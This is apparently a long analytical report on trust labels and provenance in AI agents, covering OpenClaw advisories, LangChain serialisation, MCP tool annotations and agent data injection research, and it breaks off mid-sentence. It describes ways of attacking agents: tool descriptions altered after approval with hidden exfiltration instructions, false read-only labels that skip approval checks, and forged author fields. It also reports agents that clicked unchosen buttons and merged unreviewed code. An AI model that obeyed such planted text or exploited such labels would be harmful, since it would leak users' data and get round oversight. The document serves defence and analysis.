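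The mistakes are much alike, but their ratings range from low to critical, so the ratings are a poor guide to which of these flaws mattered most to a particular owner. Six of the seven repairs came in releases numbered 2026.4, and each dealt with one route or one kind of event. OpenClaw is largely written in TypeScript, whose compiler can reject code that leaves out a required field. If every event needed a source label before it could enter the queue, a forgotten label would stop the software from building, though developers could still fill in the wrong value.

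### When a missing field means "owner"

The clearest unsafe default was in how OpenClaw identified its owner. OpenClaw reserves some tools for the owner, including those that control the gateway and schedule jobs, and it controls access to them by checking a field that records whether the sender is the owner. Miggo's *GHSA-wpg9-4g4v-f9rc* reports that the code for Discord voice conversations never set this field. The function that received the request treated the missing value as "true", so a friend who joined the owner's voice channel could use the owner's tools.

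The fix was to make the voice code always specify whether the speaker is the owner, and to assume "no" for chat and other remote input when this is unknown. The advisory also calls for tests with both owners and other speakers. A test with only the owner speaking would have passed despite the bug, because the wrong default gave the right result for owners.

The maintainers lowered this flaw's severity from high to medium, again because OpenClaw is for one trusted operator. Someone had to share a voice channel with the owner to benefit from the flaw, and the recommended setup has no untrusted people there. However, Discord voice channels are for talking to other people. The maintainers still accepted the report as valid because owner-only rules should apply everywhere.

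Missing settings caused similar trouble. GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) concerns channels that accepted messages from anyone and had no separate list of owners. OpenClaw applied the "anyone" setting to certain owner-only commands too, so anyone who could message the agent could also give it those commands. According to the documentation for the optional Twitch plugin, a list of user IDs would strictly limit access. But if the owner filled in that list and left a separate setting for roles empty, the plugin let in any Twitch user who could mention the agent. An owner who saw the list in the configuration file would reasonably have concluded that it was working.

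### Names that can change hands

OpenClaw lets owners set an allowlist of people who may use the agent through each messaging service. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reports that the Slack allowlist could match a person's display name, which some accounts can change. Someone who took a listed name could therefore get access meant for a colleague. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 and recommends listing Slack's fixed user IDs instead. It gives 2026.5.3 as the first patched version, but its database fields also list 2026.5.3-1 as affected, so a later release would be safer.

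Telegram had the same problem with usernames, which someone else can claim after the owner gives them up. The fix was to match Telegram's permanent numeric IDs. Google Chat allowlists could match either an email address or the fixed account identifier. Matching by email is a smaller risk, but a company may give a departed employee's address to a successor.

Names persist in allowlists because people can read them. An owner who reviews a list containing "Priya" and "Marco" will notice a name that shouldn't be there, but can't spot a wrong entry in a list of long numeric IDs. Software can keep the list readable by matching on the ID and showing the current name beside it.

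A fixed identifier also has to identify the right thing. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) describes an allowlist that was meant to list people who may give commands but could also accept a conversation's identifier. An owner who listed a group chat's identifier would presumably have authorised everyone in the group.

A fixed identifier also doesn't help if anyone can write it into a message. OpenClaw can receive Telegram messages by webhook, and Telegram can include a secret with each delivery to prove the message is genuine. If the owner hadn't configured that secret, OpenClaw could accept deliveries without it, and an outsider who could reach the webhook address could send a message with any sender number. Webhook mode is off by default, which limits how many people this affected.

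The optional BlueBubbles plugin, which connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage, treated every request from the network address of the computer it ran on as authenticated. Many owners put a proxy in front of the gateway. The proxy received requests from the internet and passed them on locally, so they all appeared to come from that same computer. This closely matches MITRE's warning that an address shouldn't be the only factor in authentication.

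In CVE-2026-44118, OpenClaw treated a request as the owner's if its header identified it that way, so a program on the same machine could pass as the owner. The affected path used the Model Context Protocol (which the next section covers), a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, version 2026.4.22 fixed this by issuing separate secret tokens to owners and non-owners. The gateway now identifies the owner only by the token and ignores the header.

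This is a good repair because it removes the caller's label altogether. The gateway decides who gets which token, and a caller can't turn one into the other. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) calls the tokens themselves "spoofable", apparently a confusion of the repair with the flaw. Someone who read only that entry might distrust the new tokens.

### The same mistake in an enterprise product

ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to manage IT requests, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-12420. Its Virtual Agent API lets companies offer ServiceNow's chatbots inside other services, such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, and TechInformed reports that those outside bots authenticated to ServiceNow with a shared secret. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), this secret was universal and predictable, and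 a known email address was then enough to identify the user. An outsider without an account could therefore act as any user, without a password or a second login step. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company AppOmni, who discovered the flaw, could then create an AI agent with elevated privileges. Almost anyone may know a user's email address, but ServiceNow treated this identifier as proof of identity. OpenClaw's Slack allowlist also treated an identifier as proof, though the attacker needed a Slack account.

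According to SC Media, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, before the public disclosure in January 2026. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 and gives the cause as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That covers what an impostor could do once inside, but MITRE's category for spoofed identity would better describe why ServiceNow accepted the impostor.

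### LangChain's reserved key

LangChain is a widely used framework for building agents. Programs written with it often need to save their data, for instance to continue a conversation the next day. Saving converts the data into text or a simple structure, which is called serialisation, and loading converts it back. The data can include both plain values, such as a customer's name, and LangChain's own objects, which the framework has to rebuild when it loads them.

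LangChain saves its objects as dictionaries, which pair named keys with values, and marks them with a reserved key, "lc", to distinguish them from ordinary data. When the loader finds a dictionary with this key in the expected arrangement, it rebuilds a LangChain object. It leaves other dictionaries as ordinary data.

The flaw in CVE-2025-68664 was in the saving step, where, according to NVD, the functions dumps() and dumpd() did not escape dictionaries that already contained the reserved key. Escaping data means altering it reversibly so that a program won't treat it as a command or marker. Without that step, a user's dictionary could be stored looking just like one of LangChain's saved objects, and the loader would later treat it as one. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists secret extraction as the possible effect. In an agent, those secrets could include the passwords and access keys for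 its other services.

In the shop, a customer might fill in a form whose fields the agent saves with the conversation. The agent that reads the form treats them as customer data, but when the agent reloads the conversation, they could come back as part of the framework. No stage changed a trust label, because LangChain had no separate one. The marker was in the same place as the data, so anyone who could supply the data could also supply the marker.

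The flaw affects versions before 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.5. Releases 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix it by escaping such dictionaries when saving them, so that they load as plain data. The original report, published on 23 December 2025, gave a severity score of 9.3. In January, NIST scored the flaw 8.2, disagreeing only with the judgement that the damage could spread beyond LangChain itself.

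A random suffix, like the one Amazon recommends for Bedrock's tags, would be harder to use here. It suits a tag that lasts for one request, because the application can generate the suffix and then discard it. Saved data may be stored for months, and the program that loads it would need to know the suffix, so someone would have to store that too and keep it secret from users. Escaping needs no secret, but every function that saves data must apply it, and LangChain's problem arose because two of those functions didn't.

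LangChain's default was safer than OpenClaw's because it treated a dictionary without the key as ordinary data, whereas OpenClaw trusted an event without its flag. If a LangChain developer had forgotten the key, the framework would have failed to rebuild one of its own objects, and someone would have noticed. But because the key granted trust, attackers had a reason to forge it. They had no reason to forge OpenClaw's "trusted: false" flag and gained only when a developer left it out.

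## Tools that describe their own risk in the Model Context Protocol

OpenClaw's own code decides which events to mark as untrusted. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's developer labels the tool's risk, and an AI application may use that label to decide whether to ask the user before running the tool.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), says that Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 and calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI services. A server is a program that offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. A client, which is part of the AI application, fetches these definitions and gives them to the model. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. In the shop example, the courier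 might run a server with one tool that tracks parcels and another that cancels deliveries, and the shop's agent would include the client.

### Four hints and their defaults

The specification has included four risk annotations since March 2025. A server can set each one to true or false for every tool it offers.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default if missing | What a client might do if true |
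|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the approval request |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

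If a server leaves out the annotations, the client should assume the tool makes destructive changes, reaches outside systems and is unsafe to repeat. This default fails closed, whereas OpenClaw trusted events that had no flag. It also gives honest developers a reason to annotate their tools, because their users will see fewer approval requests. But the protocol's maintainers wrote on its blog in March 2026 that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

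Honest developers can also choose the wrong value. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* gives sample annotations that mark a webhook-sending tool as safe to repeat. That depends on the receiver, since sending the same webhook to OpenClaw twice might start the same job twice.

### How Codex CLI uses the hints

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, lets users choose how it handles approval for tools from connected apps. OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*, lists "writes" as one of the modes and "auto" as the default. The file doesn't define "writes", but Vaughan (2026) does in *The Writes Mode*, based on the code change that added it in July 2026. In this mode, Codex runs tools labelled read-only without asking and requests approval for all others.

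According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before using a tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

| Mode | Labelled read-only | Labelled destructive | No annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto | Runs | Asks | Unclear |
| writes | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| prompt | Asks | Asks | Asks |

The unclear entry comes from a conflict in Vaughan's account. Vaughan lists unannotated tools as running without approval in "auto", but also says that Codex treats a tool with no destructive label as destructive, which would make Codex ask for approval. Anyone who relies on "auto" should test it with an unannotated tool.

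The advantage of "writes" mode is that it saves people's attention. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls and 45 of them only read data. Codex would request approval 50 times in "prompt" mode but only five times in "writes" mode. Given the approval fatigue that Wang and colleagues described, people may well think more carefully about each request when there are five than when there are 50. Codex also requests a new approval for every write in this mode, so one approval doesn't cover later calls.

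Now suppose the developer of one tool that writes data has labelled it read-only. The user gets four requests instead of five and has no reason to notice. The rule that a destructive label takes priority doesn't help, because a developer who wanted to avoid the request would also set the destructive label to false. The rule catches only contradictory labels, which are more likely to result from carelessness than malice.

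False labels also get a tool past other safeguards. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer agent that checks for data theft and destructive actions, but OpenAI says the reviewer evaluates only actions that already need approval, so it would never see a tool falsely labelled read-only. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, users can also block an app's destructive tools, but this setting relies on the server's destructive label. A tool's developer can therefore bypass several seemingly independent safeguards by setting two fields falsely.

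Vaughan argues that a malicious server with false annotations still can't defeat Codex if the user has configured the sandbox and the reviewer properly. This seems too optimistic, because the sandbox restricts commands that Codex runs on the user's computer, while a remote server runs on another machine. According to OpenAI's sample configuration, MCP servers also have separate controls from the sandbox's network rules.

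A list of allowed tools written by the user gives better protection. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes settings that let a user name the tools Codex may use from each server and choose an approval mode for each. If the shop allowed only the courier's tracking tool, a false label on the tool that cancels deliveries would make no difference.

### What makes a server trusted

The specification's rule for false labels, as Vaughan quotes it, is that a client "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for programmers, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

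The specification leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. But people install servers for their tools, and few inspect the code first. These clients therefore give labels from an unknown developer's server the same weight as labels from a server that the user's own company runs.

In ChatGPT's business workspaces, only owners and administrators can add custom MCP apps, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*. This makes them responsible for the decision but doesn't give them evidence about whether the tools' labels are accurate. Stacklok, a software vendor, suggests that a registry of approved servers could provide this evidence by inspecting each server's source code to confirm, for example, that a tool labelled read-only doesn't write anything outside itself.

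An inspection like this is a real cross-check, but only of the version the registry inspected. If the server runs on the developer's own machines, a user can't easily tell whether it is running the same code.

### Is an untrusted hint worth having?

MCP's designers saw the problem when they reviewed the original proposal. Co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The designers compromised by making every annotation officially a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

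The maintainers defended this compromise in their March post, arguing that most developers have no reason to lie and that the hints give clients a common vocabulary for risk. A company that runs its own servers can base its policies on the hints. Software that enforces such policies can also combine hints with other evidence, for instance to block open-world tools once an agent has read private data. The maintainers tell client developers to keep their "actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", such as sandboxes and network restrictions, and don't present hints as protection against a dishonest server.

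Critics worry more about how people use the hints. gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, observes that many developers mistook annotations for a permission system, when each is only a claim the server's author wrote into a definition. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive*, acknowledges that the mode's effectiveness "depends entirely on MCP servers correctly annotating their tools". A client that skips an approval request because of a hint is using that hint as a security control, whatever its official name.

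The maintainers' own test for new annotations supports the critics. The maintainers argue that an annotation that is valuable only when true is really a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. Skipping approval is safe only if "read-only" is true, yet in the same post they give skipping approval as an example of what clients can do with the hint. They limit the example to trusted servers, so the two sides disagree less about the principle than about whether clients will respect that limit. The critics seem right to doubt this, since the maintainers concede that most clients trust whatever the user has installed.

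Much of the disagreement goes away if clients treat hints that add a check differently from hints that remove one. A client can accept a hint from any source if it adds a check, because a false one only causes an unnecessary approval request, and a dishonest developer has little to gain from labelling a harmless tool destructive. A hint that removes a check needs a trusted source. Codex users can already apply this distinction by setting the approval mode separately for each app. Making "prompt" the default and turning on "writes" only for vetted apps would be safer than Vaughan's recommendation of "writes" as the default for all apps.

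A tool with an accurate read-only label can still be harmful. A tool that searches email changes nothing, but it can give an agent both private data and a stranger's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. None of the four annotations indicates whether a tool reads private data. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. These proposals could help a client recognise a dangerous combination of tools, but each tool's developer would still supply its labels.

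### Definitions that change after approval

A server that was trustworthy when installed can change later. In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) showed how this could happen, using a scenario with no named victim. The company says the underlying techniques date from 2025 and that attackers have since used them against a growing range of business agents.

In the scenario, a finance team builds an agent to help with supplier invoices. One of its tools comes from an outside company's MCP server and checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review. Someone later publishes an update that leaves the tool's name and user-facing summary unchanged but adds hidden instructions to the description the model reads. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects a summary of unpaid invoices and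 includes it in its call to the tool. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

This works because the approval stays attached to the tool's name after the definition changes. The people who approved the tool also saw a summary rather than the text the model reads, so they might check the summary again and find nothing wrong.

The NSA warns more generally that an MCP server that a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval, and that users often don't know about the change. In a demonstration the NSA cites, researchers built a server that showed harmless instructions at installation and switched to malicious ones after its second use, so even a careful review at installation would have approved it.

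### Pinning definitions and limiting access

Microsoft's main advice is to treat a tool's description like the agent's own instructions and review every change to it. *MCP03*, a Microsoft guide to this kind of attack, says that any change to a tool's description or behaviour should trigger a review.

A client can enforce this by pinning the definition. When the user approves a tool, the client computes and stores a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the text changes. Whenever the client fetches the definition again, it computes a new hash and compares the two. If they differ, the client blocks the tool and asks the user to approve the new version.

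The hash has to cover everything the model or the client reads, including the tool's full description, inputs and annotations. If it left out the annotations, a developer could change a tool's label from destructive to read-only without triggering a new request. Remembered approvals should also be tied to this content. Vaughan reports that when a Codex user chooses "Allow and remember", Codex stores the approval under the server, the connector and the tool's name for the rest of the session. If Codex compares nothing else, a tool whose description changed during the session would keep its approval.

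Asking for approval again after each change creates work, because honest developers update their tools too. A company with 20 servers that each change a definition twice a month would have 40 changes to review each month. People would soon approve changes by habit if each request showed the whole definition, so the client should show only what has changed.

Pinning also can't detect a change in the server's code if the definition stays the same, and it doesn't help if the definition was malicious when the user approved it. The NSA recommends cryptographic signatures on MCP messages, which would reveal tampering on the way from the server. But a signature wouldn't stop a harmful update from someone authorized to publish for that server, because they could sign the update too.

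A firmer remedy for false read-only labels is to deny the tool write access. The courier could give the shop a login that can view deliveries but not cancel them. Any attempt to cancel one would then fail, regardless of the tool's label. If the server runs on the shop's own computer, a sandbox can limit it to read-only access to files. Users often grant much more access than this. According to the NSA, people who connect GitHub's MCP server may give its tools read and write access to all their public and private repositories.

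Read-only access wouldn't have prevented the leak in Microsoft's scenario, where the agent only had to read the invoices and call an approved tool. That tool might have been correctly labeled read-only, since its job was to check bank details without changing them. In that case, a client that skipped approval for read-only tools would have sent the invoices without asking. Restricting network destinations wouldn't have stopped the call either, because the server was on the approved list.

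Stopping such a leak requires a check on the data in the call. Microsoft suggests using its data loss prevention rules to inspect the inputs to tools and block sensitive content. The NSA recommends checking each call against a fixed list of expected inputs. If the tool's approved definition allowed only a supplier's name and account number, the client would reject a call that also contained a summary of invoices. An attacker could add a new input to the definition, but if the client had pinned it, the change would trigger a new approval request. (False data inside a tool's results is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

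## Forged author and source fields in tool results

A model can misidentify the source of data even when the tool that returned the data reported its source accurately. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that outsiders can cause this error on purpose, which they call agent data injection.

Tool results usually mix fields that the tool fills in with fields that strangers fill in. When the shop's agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the customer writes the subject and body. A strict parser reliably separates these fields by fixed rules, but a language model infers the boundaries from the text as a whole and sometimes gets them wrong. A stranger can therefore write body text that the model may mistake for a field only the mail service should set.

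### A false fact instead of a new order

In ordinary prompt injection, which the study calls instruction injection, a model mistakes data for an instruction. For example, an email tells the shop's agent to forward the customer list, and the agent drops the refund it was working on. In data injection, the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data while the agent continues with the user's task. If the shop's owner asks the agent to do whatever the warehouse manager requested this morning, the agent tries to carry out a stranger's request that it believes came from the manager.

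Choi and colleagues define the difference formally. A model's input consists of an instruction *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*, and the attacker can write only in *U*. An instruction injection succeeds if the model responds much as if the attacker's text were part of *I*, and a data injection succeeds if it responds much as if the text were part of *T*. Training a model to keep *I* separate from all data does not teach it to separate *T* from *U*.

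The label in the tool result stays correct, so a refund gate written in ordinary code that reads the sender field would still get the right sender. The error affects only safeguards that rely on the model to identify the sender, such as a prompt instruction to act only on messages from staff.

### The products that failed

The researchers demonstrated the attack on several widely used agents.

| Type of product | Products | What the model got wrong | Result |
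|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Which button an identifier belonged to | Clicked a button the user never chose |
| Coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Who wrote a comment | Ran a stranger's command |
| Coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Whether it had already fetched some code | Merged code without reading it |
| Email assistants | ChatGPT, Claude | Who sent an email | Named the wrong sender |
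| Coding agent connected to Slack | Claude Code | Who posted a message | Attributed it to the channel's administrator |

In the web case, a user asked an agent to summarize the reviews on a shopping page. A review from the attacker led the agent to press "Buy Now" when it was trying to open more reviews. These agents refer to page elements by identifiers, which they assigned in a predictable order.

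In the first coding case, the user told the agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer had suggested, because anyone can comment on a public GitHub project. The agent followed this rule but misidentified the comment's author. In the second case, the user asked the agent to review an outsider's code and merge it if it looked good. The forged data was a record of the agent's own earlier work, so the agent concluded that it had already fetched the code and found it harmless. This kind of forgery is potentially the most damaging, because a forged record of a tool call can contain any field that the tool might have returned.

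These demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but not how often it would.

The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied. None of them appears to have published a fix since. In an undated post, *Agent Data Injection*, Choi writes that the shopping attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the attack in the original tests because it gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider can't easily predict.

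### Why asking the user didn't help

By default, all three coding agents show a confirmation message before they run a command. In Claude Code, the message described the command as installing a package "as suggested by maintainer". The model had written that description after misreading the comment, so a message meant to protect the user repeated the attacker's claim. Before the merge, Claude Code showed the merge command and the request's number, but nothing about the code. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the site but didn't specify which button.

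This differs from approval fatigue, because someone who read every word of these messages would probably have approved them too. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could catch the bad merge by checking the code outside the agent, but then the agent's review would serve little purpose.

An easier remedy might be to have ordinary code supply the facts on the approval screen. The web agents keep a map from each identifier to the real element on the page, so the screen could have displayed the words "Buy Now". A coding agent's software logs the tools it runs, so it could refuse a merge if the log shows that nobody fetched the code. It could also search the comments for the proposed command and display the account that actually posted it. The study did not test any of these measures, and each kind of action would need separate work, but they would give the user something to judge besides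 the model's account.

### How often models misread fields

To measure the weakness outside a full agent, the researchers gave six models 157 test cases based on tool results. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. Of these cases, 112 used JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and 45 used summaries of web pages. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data.

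On JSON, success rates ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in between. The narrow range suggests the weakness doesn't come from one company's training methods. On web pages, the rates varied much more, from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for both OpenAI models.

When nobody was attacking, the models could read the data well enough to answer 81% to 85% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly.

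### Defences in the agent test

The second test used a full agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, Slack, banking and travel tools. It compared 108 data injections with 935 instruction injections that were already part of AgentDojo. With no added defences, 53 of the data injections succeeded (49.1%), against about two of the instruction injections (0.2%).

Choi and colleagues attribute the low figure to training that teaches models to separate instructions from data. AgentDojo's age may also contribute. It dates from 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for attacks like the ones it contains, and someone who wrote instruction injections specifically for GPT-5.2 might succeed more than 0.2% of the time. Still, the gap is so large that a good score on the old attacks shouldn't be treated as evidence of safety against the new ones.

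The researchers then added defences one at a time.

| Added defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Input classifier (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Alignment check (LlamaFirewall) | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model for untrusted data (CaMeL without policies) | 25.0% |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL, normal mode) | 23.1% |
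| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| Strict data-flow tracking (CaMeL, strict mode) | 0% |

The input classifier flagged none of the 108 attacks. It looks for text that resembles an injected instruction, and a false author name contains no instruction. Even among the ordinary injections, it caught only about a third. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted criminal investigations, finds that current defences generally also try to isolate or detect instructions, so false claims get past them.

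The alignment check compares the agent's actions with the user's request. In a data injection the two match, because the user did ask for the maintainer's fix. The check allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals. A reviewer who received one of the other 13 could easily investigate the wrong thing, find no problem and approve the action.

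Fixing the plan in advance helped a little. It stops an attacker from adding steps, but a data injection usually changes a value that an existing step uses, such as a recipient or a file.

Progent did better because its rules can restrict those values. If a rule allows payments only to three named suppliers, a payment to a forged account number fails. The attacks that succeeded changed values that no rule restricted. With Progent, the agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, only slightly fewer than the 86.5% it completed without the defence. The larger burden is writing detailed rules for every tool, and the researchers know of no practical way to generate them accurately.

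CaMeL, which a later section covers, has one model read untrusted data and another choose the actions. The first model can't call tools, but it can misread a field and pass on the wrong value, which is why a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Data-flow tracking, which labels each value with its source and checks the labels in code before an action, should have caught these values but mostly didn't in normal mode. The researchers found that the software dropped the labels when the first model extracted a value from a tool result, and they reported this as a bug to CaMeL's developers. OpenClaw similarly lost the labels on the output of webhook jobs.

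Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. Few people would accept that completion rate in a general assistant, though it could be reasonable for a narrow job such as paying invoices, where the company can write exact policies and an employee can handle any refused payment. With only 108 attempts, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try something the test didn't include.

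### Random names and stripped punctuation

The researchers tested two further defences on single tool results. The first adds six random characters to the name of every field and tells the model to trust only fields that have them. As with the random tag suffix in Bedrock, a stranger writing a comment has almost no chance of guessing the characters.

On JSON, this cut the success rate to 3% or less for all six models. Most models answered ordinary questions about as well as before, though Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1%.

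The rate on JSON stayed at 3% or less even when the researchers gave the attacker the correct characters, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The extra instruction may make models read field names more carefully, in which case it would provide some of the benefit without any random characters. The researchers do not report testing the instruction alone.

On web pages, no attack succeeded without the right identifier, but with it the success rate was between 60% and 100%. Four of the six models did worse when the attacker had the identifier than with no defence. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. A random identifier that leaks can therefore be worse than a predictable one, perhaps because models treat it as a sign that the data is genuine. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), which uses random markers to separate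 a user's text from instructions, considers an attacker who obtains a marker from one reply and reuses it later. Its solution, like AWS's, is to generate a new marker for every request.

Random field names were less effective in the agent test, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded, although the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. The attacks that still succeeded mostly involved whole lists. For example, when a user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a forged entry even though its field names were wrong. A few lines of ordinary code would have added up the real transactions correctly, so developers can avoid some of these errors by doing the arithmetic in code. Random field names also work only on data with named fields, and much of what agents read is plain text.

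The second defence strips punctuation from the untrusted fields so that less of their text can look like a boundary. Older software can usually be protected by escaping a few characters, as LangChain's repair does, because a parser treats only those characters as boundaries. Models are less predictable, so the researchers had to remove many more. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less on JSON and 0–26.7% on web pages. But web addresses and file paths are useless without punctuation, and correct answers to ordinary questions fell to 68–72% on JSON and 67–81% on web pages.

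### Newer models and related tests

All six models date from 2025, and the agent test used only one of them. The study also assumes that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. That is realistic for open-source tools, whose code anyone can read, but less certain when the format exists only on a vendor's servers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on newer models. Choi's post is the only direct evidence, and it covers a single attack. Several later papers test something similar, with mixed results.

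*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. Attacks on the structure of the data succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-4o but only 1% of the time against the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. Newer models may be better at keeping fields separate, though the test involved writing documents rather than acting on tool results. The average success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 across all attack types was 10.7%, so some other type must have succeeded considerably more often. The most likely is plain falsification, which worked every time against GPT-4o.

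Attackers may not need to forge a field. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases in which someone with a legitimate role in a task makes a false claim about a matter that another source should decide. In one, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, although the order record authorises $899.99 and the user has told the agent to go by that record. Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with rules on tool calls. The rules hardly helped because issuing a refund was the agent's job and only the amount was wrong. *MetaPI* (2026) observes that when a model is trained to keep instructions and data apart, the separation doesn't verify whether someone has changed a value.

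False claims don't always change a model's decision. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which false claims in code comments that the code had already been audited made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models. The coding agents in the July study, by contrast, merged bad code after reading a forged record of a review. One plausible reason is that Thornton's models were given the code itself, with the claim visibly in a comment, whereas the agents treated the forgery as output from their own tool and never looked at the code.

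Protecting source fields from forgery is worthwhile if models rely on them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much they do in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 tasks and changing only the authority of a claim's source while keeping its wording and position the same. The open-weight models they tested chose a different action in 5.4% of cases where the claim competed with other evidence and 1.7% where it supported that evidence. For models like these, an accurate source field would seldom change what the agent does.

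## Role tags and warning labels inside the prompt

Developers can also tell a model where text came from with role tags and warning labels, which are more prominent than source fields in tool results. Role tags mark which parts of a conversation come from the developer, the user or a tool, and warning labels are plain-language notes that a passage comes from outside. OpenClaw's "untrusted" mark on system events is a warning label, so its value depends on how much it changes the model's behaviour.

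### One stream of text

The software that serves a model joins the separate messages of a chat into one run of text and tags each message with its role. The usual roles are system (rules from whoever runs the model or application), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (results from outside programs). Many models also have a tag for reasoning, the working notes they write before answering.

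Outsiders can't easily forge role tags. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern formats separate messages with special tokens that only the serving software can insert. If a customer types the same characters into an email, the software turns them into ordinary text. A model could therefore identify the role of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role name after that token. A network with just two layers could do this.

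Ordinary training doesn't force a model to identify roles by their tags. Users mostly write short requests and tools mostly return structured data, so a model can infer the role from how the text is written and nearly always be right. This fails when someone puts text that looks like a user's request inside a tool result.

Unlike Bedrock's tags, role tags have no outside filter that reads them by default, so they protect the user only to the extent that the model acts on them.

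### Training models to rank the roles

An instruction hierarchy ranks the roles so that the higher one prevails when instructions conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's rules no more priority than text from strangers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. The model was trained to follow instructions from every level if they were compatible, and to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with a higher one.

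Wallace and colleagues found that training a model to follow a ranking of instructions improved robustness by up to 63%, and that it also helped against types of attack left out of the training data. However, the trained model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks, and they expected powerful attacks to still succeed. Describing the ranking in the system message worked far less well than training.

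OpenAI has since added a developer role. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. In its example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that shouldn't give away answers, even if the student asks for them politely.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting from the highest role down. Then

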